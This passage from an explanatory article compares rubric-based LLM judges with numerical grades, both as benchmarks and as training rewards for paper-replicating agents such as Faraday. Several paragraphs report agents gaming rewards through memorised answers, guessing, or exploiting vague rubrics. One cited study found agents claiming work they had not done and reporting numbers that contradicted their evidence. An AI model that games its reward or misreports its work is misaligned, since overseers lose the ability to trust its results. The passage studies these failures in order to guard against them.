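The simpler judge uses the same model with one set of instructions for every task. Falck and colleagues chose the ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher. When the judges ranked two runs in opposite orders, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, but the difference from 50% could be due to chance (p = 0.109). In this study, the clearest benefit of the task-specific rubrics is consistency, and there is little evidence that they bring the judge closer to human opinion.

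The low agreement between experts limits how well any judge can score. Suppose the experts share an underlying view of which run in each pair is better, and each expert departs from it independently. Two experts who agree on 65% of pairs would then each match the shared view on about 77%, because 0.77² + 0.23² is about 0.65. A judge that matched the shared view perfectly would therefore agree with an individual expert on only 77% of pairs, which is a τ of 0.55. The rubric judge's τ of 0.19 means that it agrees with an individual expert on about 60% of pairs. By the same reasoning, it matches the shared view on about 67%, compared with 77% for a typical expert.

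This calculation assumes that experts share a view of what makes a replication good. They may instead have lasting disagreements, for example over whether a close copy of half the experiment is better than a rough version of all of it. In that case, no single ranking is correct, and a rubric written by one expert would record that person's preferences. People agree much more often on narrow questions, such as whether the code uses a particular loss function. A detailed rubric makes grading more consistent by replacing the general question with narrow ones, but someone still has to choose the questions and their weights.

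People agree with the judge more often when its scores for the runs are far apart. In a second study, Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which the judge had scored their own agent, Faraday, at least 0.2 higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. People ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 cases, or 71%, compared with 33% expected by chance. The judge's scores may therefore be good enough to identify clear winners, but small differences in score mean little.

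### Which grade makes a better training reward?

Grading errors do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the agent learns to repeat whatever earned the reward. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday from Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and let it delegate programming to Codex. At each training step, the agent made eight attempts at each of ten tasks. Training then made the behaviour in the better attempts more likely and that in the worse ones less likely.

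This method learns nothing from a task when all eight attempts get the same reward. If the numerical grade is pass-or-fail and the agent passes a task 2% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 85% of cases (0.98⁸). A judge that gives scores between 0 and 1 can still distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one. Replica's judge also estimates how much each turn in the run contributed to the outcome. When Falck and colleagues left those estimates out, training collapsed after about 50 steps.

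Falck and colleagues also argue that a numerical reward is easier to game, because its designers must fix the test in advance, which makes it "a fixed target for manipulation". The repetition in Faraday's training supports this concern. At ten tasks per step, its 659 steps would cover each of the 242 training tasks about 27 times, for about 218 attempts per task. If the reward had depended on matching one published number, the agent could have learned the number instead of the method. Changing the data, and therefore the correct answer, between attempts would prevent this.

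A numerical reward can also train an agent to guess if a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one. A small penalty fixes this when guesses are rarely right. If a guess has an 8% chance of matching, deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer gives guessing a negative expected score (0.08 − 0.92 × 0.1 = −0.012).

A judge is a less fixed target because it assesses the whole run afterwards, but an agent can still game it. The rubric and the judge's instructions don't change in response to the agent's tricks, and the agent can learn what earns a high score without reading the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of answers that earn undeserved credit because a machine-written rubric omits an essential criterion or states one too vaguely. Falck and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether training on open-ended tasks will reduce such gaming on a larger scale.

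What agents write about their own work can also mislead judges. In *Into the Unknown*, half of the submissions claimed work that the agent hadn't done, and nearly two-thirds reported numbers that contradicted the evidence. A judge that read only the agents' papers could have believed these claims, but the judge used by Lee and colleagues caught them because it also had the code and logs. A program that compares numbers ignores the prose, so an agent can't raise its score by describing weak results confidently.

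Faraday's results don't show which reward is better. Replica's judge rated it above both Claude and Codex on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. But Falck and colleagues had trained it to score well with that judge, and the human study covered only cases in which the judge strongly preferred it. On the training tasks, Faraday's advantage came from more extensive experiments, stronger support for the paper's claim, and better-looking figures. It only roughly matched Claude on integrity and faithfulness to the method, the two qualities that grading by final results can't assess.

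Rewarding agents for supporting a paper's claim can also penalize those that correctly report evidence against it. To test whether Faraday could handle unfamiliar problems, Falck and colleagues had Claude rewrite ten papers in two ways, once with a different dataset and once with a different claim, usually the reverse of the original. For example, a well-known finding that one correction step stabilizes training became a claim that the step is unnecessary. The judge preferred Faraday to Codex on 19 of the 20 tasks. If the original finding is true, though, a properly run experiment may contradict the rewritten paper.

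Wrong published results cause the same problem for both kinds of reward. If the correct analysis doesn't give the published number, a numerical reward gives credit for copying the number but never for honest work. Falck and colleagues largely avoided this by choosing well-regarded papers. They estimate that three large machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 new tasks a year, but some of the published results would not replicate. Training on them would require judges that can recognize such results and agents that report them honestly.
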